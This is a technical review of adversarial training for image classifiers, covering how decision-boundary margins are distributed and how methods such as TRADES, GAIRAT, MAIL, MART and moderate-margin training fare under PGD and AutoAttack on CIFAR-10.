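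*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) examines methods that add a penalty for treating clean and perturbed images differently. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients of the loss terms had opposite signs for around 50% of the parameters. Larger batches didn't reduce this share, so noise from small samples doesn't fully explain it. However, two unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs for about half of the parameters, so the terms seem to be largely unrelated rather than opposed.

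### Choosing updates by their effect on each image

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring boundary speeds during training. For each batch, it computes three gradients: one from the clean images, one from the adversarial examples, and one from the adversarial examples with slightly perturbed weights. It takes a small trial step along each gradient, records how the logit margin of every adversarial example changes, and restores the weights. It then combines the three gradients into the update that should raise these logit margins most, prioritizing examples whose margins are small or negative.

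The best combination usually subtracted some of the clean gradient. At the most cautious setting, it did so in 58% of the batches in the first epoch, and soon in almost all of them. The full update still tended to lower the clean loss, because the other two gradients point partly in the same direction as the clean one.

On CIFAR-100, the cautious setting reached 27.5% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 25.8% for training on the perturbed-weight gradient alone. On CIFAR-10, with a network of the same size, the gain was 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. A bolder setting raised PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 0.4. Ye and colleagues used test images to pick the best checkpoints for every method they compared, so all these figures may be slightly too high.

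They recorded a separate response for each image but don't report how many were negative. That count would have been a useful comparison with the results of Xu and colleagues, though not a replication, because a logit margin can rise without the boundary moving.

*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes a method that saves computation by attacking only part of each batch. It compares each image's clean-loss gradient with the batch average and gives a selection weight of zero to any image whose gradient points the opposite way. This could exclude the images that most need protection. For example, with three positive points at $+2$, one negative point at $-1$, and only the offset $b$ trainable, the negative point would get a weight of zero even though it is the closest to the boundary.

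### How much do the most vulnerable points matter for robust accuracy?

The effect on overall robust accuracy may be small. *Robust Alignment* (2026) tested training attacks whose strength differed between images near the decision boundary and the rest. Changing the strength for images near the boundary had little effect on the network's final robustness, but reducing it for the other images made the network much less robust.

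A likely reason is that an image whose margin is close to zero would need a very large gain to count as robust, so halving or doubling its margin barely changes the total. Images that are nearly robust, or only just robust, affect the total much more. So the experiment can't show whether conflicting dynamics harm the most vulnerable points, because that harm would hardly change robust accuracy at a single budget.

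## How are margins spread after training, and should all of them grow?

After standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, about one test image in seven is misclassified, while about one in six has a margin of more than twice the usual budget. Raising the training budget widens this spread, because the large margins grow and more images fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Some margins can also become too large, so the network keeps its prediction even after the object in the picture has changed.

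### Ordinary training moves the boundary towards the images

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the margins of 1,000 randomly chosen images after every epoch of ordinary training. Their main example is a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Before training, the images lay very close to the boundary. The average margin jumped during the first epoch, then fell for the rest of the run. Training and test images had similar margins, and the margins shrank even while the test error was falling, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the decline.

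The average margin can fall while the smallest margin grows. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, a problem where every distance can be computed exactly. A hyperplane can separate these digits, so the theorem about ordinary training applies, and the smallest margin rose towards its maximum. Meanwhile, the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs and kept falling even after the training error reached zero. The same happens in the four-point example of Li and colleagues. A few difficult points determine where the boundary ends up, and most of the others lose margin.

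Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in neural networks on CIFAR-10, but there it is harder to interpret. They count the margin of a misclassified image as negative, so if any image is misclassified, the minimum margin belongs to the misclassified image farthest from the boundary. If the boundary moves closer to every image, the minimum margin rises and the average distance to the boundary falls. Such a shift could explain both trends without any trade-off between images.

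The margins in these networks are also uncertain. Wu and Yu estimated them by dividing score differences by the steepest gradient they found at random inputs nearby. Their estimate of the average $\ell_2$ margin for one ordinarily trained MNIST network was 1.01. Yet the network had 87.5% accuracy under PGD with perturbations of size up to 2. If that accuracy were right, the average margin would be at least 1.75. Either the estimates were much too small or PGD missed many adversarial examples. The downward trend is more believable than the numbers, since Mickisch and colleagues found it with a different method.

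### What adversarial training changes

Mickisch and colleagues repeated their measurements with adversarial training, replacing half of each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average margin still declined, but later and much less. On MNIST it increased slightly, and the average $\ell_2$ margin was nearly twice as large as after ordinary training.

Misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they kept getting closer under both kinds of training. One would expect this if the network is correcting its mistakes, because the boundary has to reach a misclassified image before passing over it. Just after the boundary passes, the image is correctly classified with a margin near zero. These newly corrected images lower the average margin, although Mickisch and colleagues say they don't account for all of the decline in ordinary training.

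Ding and colleagues estimated the $\ell_2$ margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after each epoch, using 1,000 steps of the DDN attack. The training budget was 2.5, five times the usual one. Most margins started near zero and the average grew, but some stayed near zero throughout while others grew past 2.5. At the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA, a method that trains on each image's closest boundary point.

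Ding and colleagues concluded that adversarial training enlarges the margins of easy images and "gives up" on hard ones. However, they assign every misclassified image a margin of zero. On the test set, the adversarially trained network misclassified 35% of images and the MMA network 18%. If the error rates on the 500 training images were similar, each network correctly classified only about 3% of those images with a margin below 0.05. Training error is usually lower than test error, so this share may be higher. Still, most of the difference between 37.8% and 20.4% probably comes from images that the networks misclassified even without an attack.

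### The spread at the usual budget

Robust accuracies at several budgets are enough to reconstruct a rough distribution of margins. Xu and colleagues report that a WideResNet-28-10 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has an accuracy of 85.65% on clean images and, under AutoAttack, 79.08%, 71.24%, 53.20%, 32.94% and 16.12% at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the following distribution.

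| Margin, in units of 1/255 | Share of test images | Share per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 14.4% | – |
| 0 to 2 | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 to 8 | 18.0% | 4.5% |
| 8 to 12 | 20.3% | 5.1% |
| 12 to 16 | 16.8% | 4.2% |
| Above 16 | 16.1% | – |

At a budget of 8/255, 32.5% of the images are vulnerable. Over half of these have margins above 4/255, so the margins aren't concentrated near zero.

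The distribution of margins is broad, with a median of roughly 8.6/255 if misclassified images count as zero. At this resolution it shows no cluster just above 8/255, which one might expect because an image with a larger margin is already safe at the usual budget. AutoAttack may have missed some adversarial examples, in which case the true margins are smaller.

### Larger budgets pull the margins apart

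Ding and colleagues also trained networks at several $\ell_2$ budgets and measured the margins of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the Carlini–Wagner attack. A quarter of the images have margins below the lower quartile, and a quarter have margins above the upper quartile.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
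| 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 76.0% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 | 1.11 |
| 2.0 | 71.6% | 0.00 | 0.96 | 2.03 | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 | 1.19 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.5 enlarges margins across the whole distribution compared with ordinary training, and raises the median more than ninefold. Larger budgets mainly help images that already have large margins. Between budgets of 0.5 and 2.5, the upper quartile rises by 0.89 and the median by only 0.12. The lower quartile drops to zero because the network misclassifies more than a quarter of the images.

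The average margin still rises, so it is a poor summary of robustness. The network trained at 2.5 has the highest average margin in the table, although it misclassifies a third of the clean images.

The MMA network from the earlier comparison had a lower quartile of 0.21 and a clean accuracy of 81.2%. In the table, adversarial training at a budget of 1.0 did slightly better on both. The large group of images with margins near zero therefore comes mostly from the very large budget, and adversarial training doesn't always produce it.

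### Natural error and boundary error

Two kinds of images count against robust accuracy: those that the network misclassifies without an attack, and vulnerable points. In their 2019 paper introducing TRADES, Zhang and colleagues wrote the robust error as the sum of the two shares:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ results of Ding and colleagues show how the training budget affects each part. In the next table, the test budget is always 8/255.

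| Training budget | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08% | 94.92% | 100.00% |
| 4/255 | 9.56% | 56.95% | 66.51% |
| 8/255 | 14.86% | 38.67% | 53.53% |
| 12/255 | 22.14% | 29.64% | 51.78% |
| 16/255 | 31.14% | 22.77% | 53.91% |
| 20/255 | 38.94% | 17.93% | 56.87% |

The boundary error falls as the training budget grows, while the natural error rises. Their sum, the robust error, is lowest at 12/255, but it is less than two points lower than at 8/255, and the natural error is more than seven points higher. A lower boundary error isn't always an improvement. When a network starts to misclassify a vulnerable image, that image moves from the boundary error to the natural error, and the robust error stays the same.

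These figures describe one architecture trained only on CIFAR-10, and the trade-off becomes milder with more data. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images has a natural error of about 6% and a boundary error of about 20%. Its robust error, the sum of the two, is about 26%, roughly half the lowest in the table.

### How TRADES uses the split

TRADES gives each part of the robust error its own term in the training objective:

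$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(p(x_i) \,\|\, p(x_i + \delta_i)\big) \right].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two lists differ, and is zero when they are identical. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image, and the second penalises any change in the output within the ball. $\beta$, often 6, sets the balance between the two terms. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes the approach as replacing the natural and boundary errors with upper bounds.

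Suppose a network with two classes gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 at the worst perturbation. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so with $\beta = 6$ the TRADES loss is 1.46. If the clean probability drops to 0.7 and the other stays at 0.6, the loss falls to 0.49. Standard adversarial training gives a loss of 0.51 in both cases, because it uses only the perturbed image. TRADES thus favours less confident predictions on clean images, even when no attack within the budget succeeds.

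The penalty doesn't use the label, so it also discourages the boundary from passing near a misclassified image, even though the boundary must do so to correct the mistake. With a very large $\beta$, a constant classifier would have nearly the lowest possible loss, since its output never changes.

In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, TRADES had a natural error of 17.1% and a boundary error of 28.6% at 8/255, compared with 14.4% and 32.5% for standard adversarial training. Its robust error was about one point lower, and it left 21.6% of the images with margins above 16/255, compared with 16.1%. TRADES thus produced more misclassified images and more images with very large margins, much as a larger training budget does.

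### Excess margin in particular directions

An image's margin is its distance to the decision boundary in the nearest direction, and the boundary may be much farther away in others. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) defines the directional margin of an image $x$ along a unit vector $v$ as the smallest $|a|$ for which $x + av$ lies on the boundary. Robustness at a budget of 8/255 requires that no perturbation within that budget change the prediction. Pushing the boundary beyond that, to 30/255 in one direction, does not improve robust accuracy at that budget and may put inputs from another class on the wrong side.

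In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training enlarges margins more than necessary along some adversarial directions. They argue that this excess margin lowers clean accuracy.

Margins grew unevenly in an earlier experiment on ImageNet. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) restricted DeepFool to changing either the coarse patterns or the fine detail of an image. Fooling an ordinary network took much larger perturbations in the fine detail than in the coarse patterns, and far larger ones than adversarial training uses. Yet adversarial training increased the margin most in the fine detail.

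Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also show how a larger margin can reduce accuracy. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks use both coarse patterns and fine detail to tell classes apart. When the researchers removed the fine detail from the training images, the new network had very large margins in the directions corresponding to that detail, because it had never learned to use it. It classified 89.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for the original network. This experiment did not use adversarial training, but they argue that adversarial training works in a similar way, by making networks ignore some of the features that separate the classes.

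Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reduce excess margin by adding mislabelled helper examples to the training set. If $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attack finds for an image $x$, the helper example is $x + 2\delta$. Its label is the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts at $x + \delta$, which is usually the wrong class. The network learns to predict the true class at $x + \delta$ but the helper's label at $x + 2\delta$, which encourages the boundary to lie between one and two budgets from $x$ in that direction. The method noticeably improved clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

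Helper examples may also be useful against robust overfitting. Methods that reduce it, such as early stopping and weight perturbation, tend to lower clean accuracy. In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) added helper examples that took little extra computation to make, and clean accuracy rose with no loss of robust accuracy.

### When the true class changes inside the margin

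An image's margin, its distance to the decision boundary in the nearest direction, can be too large. Suppose a perturbation of 5/255 is enough to turn a picture of a cat into one that people would call a dog. A network with a margin of 8/255 in that direction still predicts "cat" for every input between 5/255 and 8/255 away from the original, and misclassifies them all. The best margin for this image is therefore at most 5/255.

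In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues described invariance-based adversarial examples, which are the reverse of ordinary ones because the perturbation changes an input's true class but not the network's prediction. They made small perturbations that changed the class people saw in an image, but adversarially trained networks, and even networks with robustness certificates, kept their original predictions. Training against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more prone to this error.

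Robust accuracy can't reveal the problem, because it counts the original label as correct everywhere in the ball. If a perturbation makes a cat look like a dog, a network that still answers "cat" is scored as robust. This matters at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 if Bartoldson and colleagues are right that attacks of that size invalidate the labels of about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images.

The distances between images also limit their margins. The margins of two correctly classified images from different classes can't add up to more than the distance between them, because the straight line between them has to leave the first class before it enters the second. If the images are 12/255 apart, at least one has a margin of 6/255 or less, so no training method can make both safe at 8/255.

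### Different budgets for different images

If the right margin varies between images, a single training budget is too large for some of them and too small for others. Liang and colleagues therefore set budgets according to measured margins. They take a network already trained at 8/255, estimate the training images' margins with DeepFool, and sort the correctly classified images into three groups:

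- The 40% with the smallest margins get a budget equal to the largest margin in the group.
- The next 30% get their group's average margin.
- The 30% with the largest margins get a budget equal to the smallest margin in the group.

Misclassified images get a budget of zero, so the network trains on them without an attack.

Despite its name, moderate-margin training doesn't necessarily use small budgets. Applied to the test margins of the WideResNet above, the rule would give budgets of about 8/255, 11/255 and 14/255, so the attack would have the usual strength even for the images nearest the boundary.

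Liang and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods, with competitive robustness, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It isn't clear how much the budgets contributed, because the method also changes the loss and trains the network to imitate another network, adversarially trained at a smaller budget.

*Robust Alignment*, from 2026, goes further and weakens the attack on images close to the boundary. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, these were correctly classified images that an attack of size 0.8/255 could make the model misclassify. Reducing their training perturbations to that size improved clean accuracy and had little effect on robustness. The paper argues that full-strength perturbations of these images act as noise and make the boundary needlessly complicated. The full method also penalizes inconsistent outputs on augmented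 images, and it improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

The small effect on robustness is less surprising if few images are this close to the boundary. If margins between 0 and 2/255 are spread evenly, around 3% of images in the WideResNet distribution would have margins below 0.8/255. The gain in clean accuracy is harder to explain by the number of images alone, but it fits with the experiment of Lee and colleagues, in which removing hard training images late in the run made the network more robust on test images.

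Both methods use the network's current margins to decide how strongly to attack each image. But an image can have a small margin either because it really is close to another class or because the network has not yet learned to recognise it. The boundary should stay near the image in the first case and move away in the second, and the margin alone doesn't show which case applies.

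## Can training favour vulnerable points without measuring their margins?

It can, but the results have been disappointing. Measuring a margin takes a separate search for the closest boundary point, so several methods keep the usual PGD attack and weight each image by an easily computed sign of vulnerability, such as the number of steps the attack needed. These methods scored higher than plain adversarial training when tested with PGD, but the best-known one scored 15 percentage points lower when tested with AutoAttack.

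### Counting attack steps

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which multiplies each image's adversarial loss by a weight. The paper reports that even networks large enough to fit every clean CIFAR-10 image were far from fitting all the perturbed ones after 100 epochs. As training goes on, more images withstand the attack. The paper argues that these images then outweigh the vulnerable ones in training and cause robust overfitting.

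Let $\kappa$ be the number of PGD steps for which an image keeps its correct label, out of a maximum of $K$, usually ten. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

divided by the sum of the weights in the batch. The constant $\lambda$ sets how many steps an image must withstand before its weight drops. With $\lambda = 0$, an image that is wrong from the start has a weight of almost 1, one that holds out for five steps has 0.5, and one that withstands all ten has 0.00005. Images that survive the attack therefore almost vanish from the loss. In the designers' CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, all images counted equally for the first 30 of 100 epochs, because an early decision boundary says little about which images will be hard to protect.

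GAIRAT estimates a point's margin by multiplying the step count by the step size. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, however, four steps are enough to reach the edge of the ball, so higher counts reflect how hard the search was rather than the distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, found that the count also depends on the attack's path. On one image, 50 steps of PGD failed, and the loss had stopped rising after about 14, so GAIRAT would have given the image almost no weight. Yet a version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size fooled the network on the same image at step 15.

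### Weights from the network's output

Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed MAIL, which replaces the step count with a difference of probabilities at the perturbed image:

$$m_i = p_y(x_i + \delta_i) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(x_i + \delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(m_i - \beta)}}.$$

MAIL then rescales the weights so that they average 1. The measure $m$ is not quite a logit margin, although Xu and colleagues call it one. With two classes, $m = \tanh(\phi/2)$, where $\phi$ is the logit margin. So $m$ can't exceed 1, but like the logit margin it depends on the scale of the scores.

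The two versions of MAIL use very different settings. MAIL-AT weights the ordinary adversarial loss, with $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$. If the attack leaves the correct class exactly tied with a wrong one, the image gets less than a hundredth of the weight of an image that the model misclassifies with near certainty under attack. MAIL-TRADES weights only the second term of the TRADES loss, the penalty for changing the output, with $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0$. Its largest possible weight is only about seven times its smallest.

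MART emphasizes misclassified images during training. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, based it on an experiment with an adversarially trained network that misclassified 13% of its clean training images. When they retrained the network without perturbing those images, robust accuracy on the test set dropped drastically. Leaving an equally large set of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. On the misclassified images, the weaker FGSM attack worked about as well as PGD, but penalizing unstable outputs helped considerably.

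The MART loss for one image, with $\hat{x} = x + \delta$, is

$$-\log p_y(\hat{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(\hat{x})\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big).$$

*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the usual value of $\lambda$ as 6. The weight $1 - p_y(x)$ is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. The second term penalises the strongest wrong class, which cross-entropy alone doesn't single out. If the true class has a probability of 0.3, the second term is 0.08 when the other nine classes share the rest evenly and 0.92 when one of them has 0.6.

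### Changing the attack instead of the loss

Another option is to give each image its own budget. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance adaptive adversarial training in 2019. It stores a budget $\epsilon_i$ for every training image and adjusts it by a small amount $\gamma$ at each visit:

$$\epsilon_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \epsilon_i + \gamma & \text{if the image withstands an attack of size } \epsilon_i + \gamma, \\ \epsilon_i & \text{if it withstands only } \epsilon_i, \\ \epsilon_i - \gamma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

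The method averages the result with the old budget to avoid sudden jumps. Customised adversarial training (2020) also adapts the budget to each image, and makes the label less certain as the budget grows. MMA, by Ding and colleagues, sets the budget to the margin itself, so it has to search for that margin.

These rules treat vulnerable images in the opposite way to GAIRAT, by attacking them less strongly. A theorem by Ding and colleagues partly justifies this, because lowering the adversarial logit loss is guaranteed to enlarge an image's margin if the attack budget equals that margin, but not if the budget is larger. However, a hard image may keep a small budget throughout training.

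Besides selecting images by their gradients, *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, from December 2025, tests selection by logit margin. This version computes the logit margin $\phi$ of each clean image and draws a quarter of the batch for the attack, with probabilities proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|\phi(x)| + c},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss is the average adversarial loss on the selected images plus a multiple of the clean loss on the whole batch. Because of the absolute value, a badly misclassified image is as unlikely to be drawn as a very safe one, while GAIRAT would give it the highest weight.

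On CIFAR-10, this selection reached 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. So the logit margin picks out useful images. The time saved was modest, 199 minutes against 256. The reported results also cover only PGD, which is a concern because GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD did not hold up under other attacks.

### Results under AutoAttack

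Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with several of these methods and tested them with AutoAttack. The third column is the drop in accuracy from no attack to an attack with a budget of 2/255, which estimates the share of test images classified correctly but with very small margins.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Margin up to 2/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
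| Plain adversarial training | 85.65% | 6.6% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| MART | 83.37% | 6.8% | 52.91% | 18.80% |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 9.9% | 38.16% | 7.55% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 5.2% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 83.96% | 6.3% | 50.14% | 16.98% |

GAIRAT lost robustness at every budget tested, and it left more images with very small margins, the ones it was supposed to help, than plain training did. At 8/255, MAIL-TRADES was three points below plain adversarial training and about four points below TRADES. The comparison with TRADES is the fairer test of the weights, since they are the only difference between the two methods.

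Wang, Liu and colleagues got a better result for MAIL-TRADES, their own method. On a slightly deeper network, it reached 53.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.40% for TRADES and 48.46% for plain adversarial training. On a ResNet-18, it beat TRADES by 2.5 points. The plain baseline of Xu and colleagues was almost five points higher, perhaps because they trained for 200 epochs and averaged the weights, but MAIL-TRADES evidently didn't benefit in the same way. Whether MAIL-TRADES improves on TRADES seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

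Both groups found that GAIRAT did much worse than plain training. MART did about as well as plain training in the table and about three points better in the experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues. MART also changes the loss the least, because every image keeps its full adversarial loss and the weight applies only to an extra penalty.

### Why GAIRAT looked strong under PGD

GAIRAT's designers reported 57.81% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for plain adversarial training, using the best checkpoint of each. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then multiplied the logits by ten before computing the attack's cross-entropy. This single change affects the attacker's gradient but not the network's predictions. GAIRAT's accuracy at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, whereas the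 attack became weaker against a plain adversarially trained network. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps hadn't exposed the problem, because extra steps in a poor direction help little.

Hitaj and colleagues describe this as a subtle form of gradient masking. It can arise when the logits are close together. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, its strongest rival 0.9, and the other eight classes 0. An attacker only needs to close the gap of 0.1 between the rival and the true class. But the cross-entropy gradient raises the wrong classes in proportion to their probabilities, and the rival has only 24% of the wrong classes' total probability, so most of the attack's effort goes into raising the other eight. Multiplying the logits by ten increases the rival's share to 99.9%, which concentrates the attack on the rival.

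If this is what happens in GAIRAT networks, attacks based on score differences should also work well on them, and they do. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Wang, Liu and colleagues, GAIRAT had 54.81% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 39.86% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and 33.35% under AutoAttack. The pattern was milder for MAIL-AT, which beat plain adversarial training by more than six percentage points under PGD but did 0.7 points worse under AutoAttack.

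GAIRAT's designers acknowledge that it does less well against some other attacks, but argue that training against one attack can't be expected to protect against all of them. This argument is unconvincing because plain adversarial training trains against the same attack and loses much less of its measured robustness under AutoAttack.

### Why extra weight does so little

Gradient masking explains why PGD overrated GAIRAT, but not why GAIRAT's true robustness was lower. To look for the cause, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, examined the logit margins of attacked CIFAR-10 training images. After plain adversarial training, the margins formed two groups, one near zero and one well above it. After training with GAIRAT, MAIL, MART or MMA, they formed a single sharp peak near zero. Compared with plain adversarial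 training, these methods reduced the margins of easy images without increasing those of hard ones.

The exponential loss makes it clear why a weight is such a weak tool. Multiplying a loss of $e^{-\phi}$ by $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-\phi} = e^{-(\phi - \log w)},$$

so a tenfold weight has the same effect as lowering the image's logit margin by 2.3. In a linear classifier whose weights have a norm of 100, this corresponds to a distance of 0.023. Very small weights matter more. GAIRAT's 0.00005 is equivalent to adding 10 to the logit margin of an image that is already safe, so almost nothing stops the boundary from moving back towards it. The image regains its weight only once the attack starts to succeed again. This could be why so many images end up near zero.

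Kanai and colleagues analysed a related problem in which gradient descent with infinitely small steps moves the logits of one image directly, starting from zero. After a long time $t$, with $K$ classes, weighted cross-entropy gives a logit margin of about $\log(Kwt)$, and again a tenfold weight adds only 2.3. They propose a different loss for images with small logit margins:

$$\ell_{\text{OVR}} = -z^y + \sum_k \log\big(1 + e^{z^k}\big).$$

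This one-vs-the-rest loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The logit margin it produces grows like $2\log(wt)$ and eventually becomes twice as large as under cross-entropy, whatever the weights.

The theorem alone isn't evidence of greater robustness, because logit margins can grow without the boundary moving. The experiments are more persuasive, because switching to the new loss for the hard images and keeping cross-entropy for the rest beat plain adversarial training and all four methods above under AutoAttack. So it seems possible to favour vulnerable images using only their logit margins, as long as the easy images keep their full loss.

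### A larger logit margin can mean a shorter distance

Xu and colleagues put part of the blame on the signs of vulnerability themselves, since neither a step count nor a difference of outputs is a distance. The logit margin does have a guaranteed connection to distance, through the Lipschitz bound. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, with a separate Lipschitz constant $L_k$ for the logit of each class, the bound is

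$$R(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\phi(x)}{L_y + \max_k L_k}.$$

Kanai and colleagues use this bound to count images that an attack might cause the network to misclassify. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, credit Tsuzuku and colleagues with the general idea but replace the global constant with a local estimate for standard pretrained networks. Their guarantee therefore holds only for inputs where the estimate is large enough.

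Even a tight bound can rank points wrongly, because the constants have to cover the steepest slope anywhere. Consider a two-class classifier on a line, with the logit margin

$$\phi(x) = \min\left(4x,\; \frac{10 - x}{2}\right)$$

for points of the positive class. The boundary lies at 0, where the slope is steep, and at 10, where it is shallow. The logit margin never changes by more than 4 per unit of distance, so $\phi/4$ is a lower bound on the margin. The last column gives the logit margin after the worst perturbation of size 2.

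| Point | Logit margin | Lower bound | True margin | Logit margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The point at 1 has twice the logit margin of the point at 6 but is only a quarter as far from the boundary. At a budget of 2, the point at 1 is vulnerable and the point at 6 is safe. Selection by clean logit margin would still be twice as likely to pick the safe point as the vulnerable one on a single draw.

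MAIL avoids this particular mistake by using the perturbed input. If the attack finds the worst perturbation, the logit margin there is negative for a vulnerable point and positive for a safe one. Its size is less reliable than its sign, because on a constant slope $a$ the logit margin under attack is $a(R - \epsilon)$, so steepness can outweigh distance. In the table, the point at 1 looks much more vulnerable than the point at 9.5, even though the point at 1 has twice the margin.

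### How often the two margins agree

Such reversals are fairly uncommon in robust networks. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins and its true margins put all inputs in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the table above, the two margins give the same order for two of the three pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.33.

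They tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, and estimated the $\ell_\infty$ margins of all 10,000 test images with FAB. For 30 of the networks, $\tau$ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the margins ordered 84% to 92% of image pairs the same way. Ten CIFAR-10 networks trained for $\ell_2$ robustness and five ImageNet networks gave similar values, from 0.63 to 0.80. Consistency didn't depend on how robust a network was.

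The two exceptions, both on CIFAR-10, were an MMA network with a $\tau$ of 0.28 and a DyART network with 0.43. Both methods train on points at or near the decision boundary, which may change how scores relate to distance elsewhere. But an MMA network trained for $\ell_2$ robustness had a $\tau$ of 0.66, so this can't fully explain the exceptions.

The logit margin is useful for spotting vulnerable images when $\tau$ is high. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, a threshold that caught 95% of the images with margins below 8/255 also flagged 23% of the safe images. For the two exceptions, such a threshold flagged more than 80% of the safe images.

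Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee consistency, as the example on a line also shows. They suggest that consistency arises when the layers before the final one preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. The slopes would then be similar for all images. Those layers retained information about distance even in the exceptions, MMA and DyART. A small extra network, trained on the internal features of 5,000 images with estimated margins, produced scores that raised $\tau$ to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART.

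### Before the network is robust

All of these networks had finished training, but a weighting method has to rank images while the boundary is still moving. At the start, nearly every margin is close to zero, so small differences in slope could easily change the ranking. GAIRAT and MAIL avoid this stage by weighting all images equally at first, for 74 epochs in MAIL's case. The selection method from December 2025 starts using logit margins after only two epochs, and there is no comparable evidence that they track distance that early. It still outperforms random selection, which suggests that the logit margins are of some use.

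Training on a proxy may also make the proxy worse, since a network can raise its logit margins by making its scores steeper without moving the boundary. The results of Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues contain a slight hint of this. Their MART network had a $\tau$ of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for a network with the same architecture and standard adversarial training. They didn't test GAIRAT or MAIL.

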